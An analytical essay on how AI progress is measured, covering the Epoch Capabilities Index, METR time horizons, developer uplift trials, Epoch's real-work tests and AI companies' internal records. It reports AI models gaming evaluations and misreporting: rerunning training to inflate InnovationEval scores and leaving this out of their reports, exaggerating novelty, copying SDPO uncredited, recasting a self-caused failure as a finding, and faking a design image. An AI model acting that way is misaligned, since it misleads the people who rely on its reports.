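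A single scale also assumes that benchmarks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, adds human test-takers to the data and finds that this assumption fits poorly, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It instead gives each test-taker four separate abilities. One dimension is easier to defend for comparing language models with one another, which is what Epoch built the index for, but a model that is unusually strong in one field will still get a misleading average.

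### The slope since September 2024

These are some of the models that held the record on the index when they came out. The November score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others from Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 (122–129) |
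| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 (133–138) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 (153–157) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 (159–165) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 (159–166) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Since then the record has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. A line through the record-holding models without such reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

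Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, well above the 168 that Epoch AI's fit predicted for mid-November. That puts it about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the top of the 90% prediction interval, 164.5 to 174.1. In mid-August the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, two points below the trend. When progress comes in steps this large, some scores will land above any trend line and others below it, so one high score is weak evidence that the slope has changed. Epoch also re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive, so scores from September and November are not perfectly comparable.

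### Testing for acceleration

Whether a trend's slope has changed depends on what it is compared with. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. The eight were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning, a line that could bend once if the data justified it, and five curves that steepened smoothly at different rates, the fastest being a hyperbola. Because the METR data are logarithms, a straight line through them already means exponential growth in hours.

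Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, measured the error, then added one more data point and repeated. For the ECI, the first round used only data up to June 2024. Epoch also checked whether choosing the leading models differently, or dropping individual data points, would change which curve predicted best.

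On three of the four measures, an alternative predicted better than the single straight line. The best predictor overall was the pair of lines, with a jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several of the smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data support acceleration without establishing its form or the current growth rate. Epoch also divided the models into two groups after seeing their results, which gave the pair of lines an advantage that testing on later data doesn't remove.

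The three measures are not fully independent, because the ECI includes programming and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, and warns that AI progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

WeirdML V2 is a small test of that warning. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A single straight line predicted its results best, as one would expect if the acceleration came from training on particular kinds of tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change of slope, so the lack of evidence for acceleration on WeirdML V2 does not show that there was none.

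The timing of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, looked for a single break in each series. It placed the ECI's break in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and the break in METR's horizon in October 2024, when growth became 40% faster. The April date is five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

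One possible explanation is that some of the speed-up began before reasoning models came out. In Epoch's own scores, the record among models without reasoning rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, nearly twice the 6 points a year of the fitted line. That line is so shallow largely because the record had barely moved in the year after GPT-4. These end points favour this explanation, and the individual scores are uncertain by several points. The speed-up may also have no single start date. In its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Epoch AI says that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single break its method looks for.

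### From a straight line to an exponential

The straight line on the ECI is compatible with the exponential on METR's chart, because the ECI is closer to a logarithmic scale than to a count. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by 19 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and by three on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Steady growth in points therefore means exponential growth in the odds of success.

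A linear rise in the ECI does not imply exponential growth in METR's time horizon either. That inference requires each doubling of the time a task takes humans to add the same amount of difficulty, an assumption the ECI does not need.

Suppose ability on some index rises by 12 points a year, and each doubling of task length adds 4 points of difficulty. The horizon then doubles three times a year, which is eightfold growth. If each doubling beyond a week added only 2 points, the horizon would grow 64-fold a year once models reached week-long tasks. If each added 8 points, it would grow less than threefold. The index would still rise by 12 points a year in all three cases. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a real example of difficulty rising unevenly with task length, and nobody has enough timed tasks to check for similar unevenness beyond a day or two.

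Actual models also depart from the fixed relationship between ECI scores and task lengths that any conversion has to assume. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have ECI scores within a tenth of a point of each other, but METR's January estimates of their time horizons were 214 and 320 minutes. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be real, since a model can be better at long software tasks than its average over 41 benchmarks would suggest.

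If a fixed number of ECI points matched each doubling of METR's time horizon, growth on both measures would also have to speed up by the same factor. In Epoch's earlier analysis, growth on the ECI nearly doubled while growth in METR's horizon rose by 40%. The later study, which used two separate lines, found a broadly similar speed-up of two to three times on both, so the mismatch may come from fitting a single break to noisy data. The ECI uses tests that METR did not design, and it supports METR's finding that models have improved steadily, and more quickly since 2024. It can't confirm any particular doubling time, because no one measured how long people take to complete its tasks.

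## Experiments that test AI on real work

Almost all the tasks behind the trends described so far can be scored by software. In ordinary work, a colleague or client usually judges the result, the instructions leave things out, and some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. Since 2025, several studies have tested whether success on these software-scored tasks carries over to ordinary work. Where AI works alone, they mostly find that it does much worse than its test scores suggest.

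As with computer use, horizons on ordinary work could be far shorter than on METR's suite and still double just as fast. They would grow more slowly only if the gap widened. If the gap went from tenfold to fortyfold over two years while the horizon on METR's suite doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on ordinary work would double 4.7 times instead of 6.7, or once every 5.1 months. Finding out whether the gap is changing requires at least two comparable studies from different dates.

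### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap inside METR's original suite. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how these tasks differ from hard real-world tasks. The factors include whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel and whether the environment is dynamic. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

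One would expect this if messiness lowers the logit of success by a fixed amount. For a model whose success curve has a slope of 0.6, lowering the logit by 1.2 would reduce a 50% chance of success to 23% and divide the model's time horizon by four. If the reduction and the slope were the same for every model, the doubling time would not change.

The analysis covers models up to o3. Software could score the results of even the messier tasks, so the analysis compares clean tasks with somewhat less clean ones. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

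In samples of failed runs, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two samples are not directly comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information nobody had given them, and both situations are common at work.

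In another check, agents attempted the issues from METR's own code that maintainers had fixed much faster than contractors had. The agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. This supports comparing a model's time horizon with the work of a newcomer rather than an experienced employee.

### Automatic scores and human judges

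In SWE-bench Verified, a change to a program counts as successful if the program then passes a set of automatic tests. The people who maintain the software also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. According to a March 2026 summary in the Spanish version of METR's research notes list (*Notas de investigación*), maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent AI agents.

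If maintainers reject half of the changes that pass the benchmark, an agent that scores 80% would produce an acceptable change about 40% of the time. The effect on the trend depends on how the rejection rate changes. If the benchmark score doubles from 40% to 80% and the rejection rate stays at half, the share of acceptable work also doubles, from 20% to 40%. If the rejection rate falls from three quarters to half over the same period, the share quadruples, from 10% to 40%, and the benchmark understates progress.

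Converting the rejection rate into a time horizon is harder. If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes regardless of task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, even on the shortest tasks, and the 50% horizon would practically disappear. If most rejections came on long tasks, the horizon would shrink but remain measurable. The result also applies to agents that get no comments on their work, and a reviewer's comments might be enough to get many of the rejected changes accepted. METR warns that benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are without better prompting or human feedback.

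Human review is expensive, so test builders are tempted to have a model do it. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those judges with an AI agent that opens and compares the AI's work and the human freelancer's. The developers set the agent's strictness so that its acceptance rate across four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, matched the human judges' 3.3%. On two newer models, it accepted far more work than the human judges did.

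The automatic judge scored older models accurately but newer ones too highly, so a chart based on its scores would have shown false acceleration. If it had overrated every model equally, the scores would have been too high, but the trend might still have been right. Newer models can also produce work that looks better than it is. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its design. The Center for AI Safety shows that picture next to the 3D model GPT-5.5 delivered.

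### Developers with and without AI

The studies above test AI working alone, but most people use it as an assistant. METR's first randomised trial of AI assistance ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected most to take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether to allow AI, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

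This result may be consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour, because the developers knew their projects well and METR's horizons are based on people who don't. If the ratios from METR's own code applied here, a task that took one of these developers an hour would take a contractor between 5 and 18 hours, well beyond the model's horizon. An expert could easily spend more time checking and correcting such a model's work than the model saved. The developers were also free to ignore the AI, so the slowdown implies that they often misjudged when it would help. METR (2026) says that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable, as it had found in this trial.

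METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The last column of the table shows the change in time as a speed relative to working without AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
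| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so the second trial alone did not establish a speed-up. The change between the trials is somewhat stronger evidence. If the first two rows are treated as independent, a rough calculation shows that a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the second row covers only the participants who agreed to return, and they may differ from the other six.

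METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

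Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial shows no saving.

The way developers worked during the trial may also have skewed the results. Some were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the recorded times without AI are too short. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how much time each task had taken. A few problems could make AI look more useful than it was. Developers said that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, and that the quality of the finished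 work differed, so the time saved was not always on equally valuable work.

METR thinks the missing people and tasks matter most, which would make its estimates a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest a "material acceleration". The direction is plausible, but METR's own update calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase. The best-supported conclusion is that AI stopped slowing down this kind of developer sometime in 2025.

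As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this design will keep getting worse. METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but increase it in the participants. Finally, it has explored using records of normal work, including 5,305 Claude Code sessions by its own technical staff, to put an upper limit on the time AI saves.

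### A comparison between two models

METR's next experiment avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

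The design avoids several problems of the developer trials because participants can't withhold tasks, nobody has to give up AI, and METR counted only active human time. But it compares people using a newer model with people using an older one. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, so the result can't be compared with the 1.22 in the table above.

The figure of 1.8 also depends on how quickly the task yields diminishing returns. If people using Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 20 by the end, people using Fable 5 would count as 1.8 times as fast if their script ran just one minute faster at the 4.4-hour mark. If the Opus 4.6 group instead improved steadily from 60 minutes to 20, its script would take 38 minutes after 4.4 hours, and the Fable 5 group's would have to run 18 minutes faster for the same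 1.8 figure.

The pilot used a single task whose result can be timed, the kind of work on which AI does best. METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its main research. The pilot is mainly useful as a method for measuring change. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, and METR could give the same task to new participants with each later model. That would show the trend in how much AI helps people, which neither the developer trials nor the time horizon provides.

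### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI proposed picking tasks people regularly do at work, having AI attempt them, and repeating the test to see how much better it gets. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this with parts of his own job. The AI agents failed every task, though Ho predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks came from graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). This setup was meant to be closer to a job than existing benchmarks of economically valuable work.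 *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three of those benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that their tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean AI could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision, and the criteria the models failed may be the hardest.

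The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. METR had similar trouble with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

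Epoch ran the test again in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A standard that requires everything to be right can hide a lot of progress. A model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten criteria will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 80% this rises to 11%, and at 90% to 35%. Real criteria are not independent, but the share of acceptable work follows a similar pattern, staying near zero for a long time and then rising quickly. Two rounds in which every model fell short are therefore weak evidence that progress on this work is slow.

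Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but measuring a trend would require keeping them. The test also has only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation that judged the results itself, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how they handle office work in general.

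### Rediscovering a research result

Epoch's InnovationEval tests AI on a larger task, a complete machine learning research project. An agent starts with a strong existing method for training a language model after its initial training, and has to invent a better one. Epoch compares the agent's improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

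Neither model discovered a method comparable to SDPO. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, and made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task.

Those excluded gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good results. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points too high. Both models had written in their reasoning that reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also exaggerated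 how new the methods were. A person would have had to check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so these models have difficulty carrying out a research idea as well as coming up with one.

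InnovationEval sets a demanding human benchmark because it compares AI with SDPO, a published success, and leaves out all the researchers who tried to improve training and failed. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not match SDPO either. The test is good evidence that these models can't reliably produce publishable advances on their own, but it doesn't measure how far they are from an average researcher. It also compares AI with just one paper, and another might have been much easier or harder to match.

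### The shortage of repeated tests

Owen and Bye believe that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, but they have not tested this. InnovationEval is also harder to repeat than an ordinary benchmark. Once new models have been trained on the SDPO paper, Epoch needs a different paper, and any change in scores could then come from the choice of paper.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to showing a trend because human judges have applied the same standard to several generations of models. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%, according to Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The index has 240 projects, so Manus succeeded on about six and Gemini on about two, too few to rank the agents with confidence. The four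 models used to tune the automatic judge, the latest from early 2026, had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The Center for AI Safety then reported a significant increase with newer models, among which Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plans and the most detailed 3D models.

This pattern of little change followed by a marked rise is compatible with steady improvement, for the same reason that Epoch's all-or-nothing standard can hide progress. Because of the pattern, a doubling time calculated from the acceptance rate would depend heavily on which months it covered. AI companies now also publish success rates on their own research tasks, which may provide a longer series. The most direct comparison of growth on cleaner and messier work is still the one by Kwa and colleagues. Its newest model dates from April 2025, before most of the growth that the 3.6-month doubling time describes.

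## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies' own records are the closest thing to a repeated test of ordinary work. Company researchers give agents tasks every day because they need the results, and the company can track from month to month how those tasks turn out, including with unreleased models. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Google has begun to publish similar ones, and METR has examined Anthropic's records from inside the company.

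### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI released two reports titled *Research acceleration* in September and November 2026. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, explains the method. OpenAI starts from sessions in which members of its research organisation used coding agents, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task ended, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome remains uncertain. It groups the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and omits data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

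Both the human times and the outcomes are therefore estimates, and excluding tasks with unclear outcomes adds some uncertainty. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI judge can also start to overrate work as it gets better looking, as happened with the Remote Labor Index.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, uses an updated method, so its figures do not simply continue the September series. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

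| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Requiring agents to work without any intervention is a strict condition. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed over 70% of such tasks with or without help, including the 35% they completed alone.

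Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. On a success curve with METR's typical slope of 0.6, that difference corresponds to about four doublings of task length. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the same models at the same company would have a horizon about 16 times longer for monitoring than for serving code.

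This spread makes the averages sensitive to what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of these tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the models. A shift like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably. Researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

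Company records can also show how much people rely on agents, which no benchmark measures. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used $23,000 a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. Researchers clearly value the agents, but neither the spending nor the survey measures how much work the agents get done. The spending partly reflects a switch to more expensive models, and the survey's trade-offs were hypothetical.

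### Do these records refute the charts?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons based on benchmark scores are much longer than those on real research work inside AI companies. Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons at 80% success and compares them with horizons calculated from the companies' own data, which for Google come from the Gemini 4 model card. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

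Naam discusses three objections in an addendum: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

The index conversion probably inflates the largest ratios. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. But Faisal's account of METR's November update suggests that the best recent models have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The ratio of 33 is more plausible, because multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, close to the 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours that a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply. A faulty conversion could therefore explain why Naam gets 133 instead of 33, but it hardly explains why the gap is so large even at a ratio of 33.

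A lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the gap either, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI's and Google's models with horizons inside the same two companies. At most, it would mean that the gap is smaller at Anthropic. To close a 33-fold gap through better models alone, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. In November, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic has reported that Claude completed 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in the company's own work in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. But those tasks are classified by difficulty, not by how long they take a person, so the figure can't be compared with time horizons.

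Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam. A researcher may ask an agent for something that the available data can't support, or that requires a decision only the researcher can make. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, whereas ordinary work is full of them. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical model that has a 50% horizon of eight hours on feasible tasks and a slope of 0.6:

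| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 h | 1 h 37 min |
| 10% | 6 h 11 min | 43 min |
| 15% | 5 h 18 min | 20 min |
| 20% | 4 h 26 min | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon shrinks to two-thirds of its length, but the 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth, because the model must succeed on 94% of the feasible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore makes the comparison very sensitive to a few tasks that no agent could have done.

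Another difference, which may matter even more, is that METR's human times are for skilled people new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who already knows the code. On METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratios applied at OpenAI, a 12-minute task there would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. Together with a fivefold reduction from impossible tasks, this would produce a gap of 25 to 90 times, enough to account for Naam's 33 without an error in either measurement.

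Naam is still right that a model with a one-week horizon can't reliably handle a week of an OpenAI researcher's work. OpenAI's data are a much better guide than METR's to how often OpenAI researchers can leave an agent alone.

### Growth inside OpenAI

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The published success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and drawing a success curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

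| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizon grows slowly, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon grows at close to the rate on METR's suite. The two rates differ because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and lowered its slope from 0.69 to 0.46. The 80% figures also require extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter band, where a small change in slope makes a large difference. With a constant slope of 0.6, the rise in success in the shorter band would imply a doubling every 4.0 months and the rise in the longer band a doubling every 3.3 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months.

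A constant share of impossible tasks, like a uniform error in human times, would not slow measured growth, but a rising share would. If the share rose from 10% to 15% while the hypothetical model's horizon on feasible tasks doubled from 8 hours to 16, its measured 80% horizon would fall from 43 minutes to 39. The share could easily rise if researchers delegate more ambitious work as agents improve. It's also possible that agents' reliability really is improving more slowly than their ability to do long tasks. No one can distinguish these explanations using OpenAI's figures without also examining why agents still fail on short tasks.

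The records support Naam much more on the length of the time horizon than on how fast it is growing. Two bands over seven months are too little to establish a doubling time, and changes in delegation could bias the estimate in either direction. But at the 50% level, the records give no reason to think progress is much slower on real research tasks than on METR's suite.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

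METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. A small team spent eleven weeks on internal data about benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

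The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores for public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same slope before and after, rather than as an acceleration. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

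Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 127. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Scores therefore rose by 13 points a year over the first period and 25 over the second, a ratio of 1.9. The data are too imprecise to support so close a match, since moving the middle score by two points in either direction would change the ratio to 1.6 or 2.2.

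When METR included models from all developers, its own estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Epoch's scores suggest that part of the difference also came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In late 2025 Anthropic's best model was about five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and a year later Anthropic held the record. Over the same period, the record among all companies rose by about 21 points a year, 1.5 times the 14 points a year that Epoch had fitted since September 2024. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore probably a poor estimate of how much the whole field has sped up.

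### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone who read all of it might still reach a different figure.

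Outsiders can work out what the estimate implies. Cotra (2026) does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without having worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, so labour alone must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

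That is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff informally report, but such reports are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey had too few respondents and problems with its framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It is also unclear what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier and smaller estimate, takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that AI helps as much as doing *everything* four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It considered a speed-up that large very unlikely at the time. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and AI makes that half four times faster, the engineer is only 1.6 times as fast overall.

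The required speed-up would also be much smaller if Anthropic had increased its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

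Doubling the rate of progress requires 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, or twice as much of both. Doubling labour alone would raise the rate by only 46%, so AI would directly account for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion.

This argument relies on an incentive rather than on data about Anthropic's experiments, but OpenAI's September report shows why the possibility is realistic. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than ever, and its available computing power had also grown significantly. The disagreement is partly about how much credit to give AI. If a company buys more computing power because AI has made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with the whole gain or only with the part it would have produced without the added computing power. The estimate that Anthropic has sped up is therefore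 better supported than the 80% attributed to AI.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

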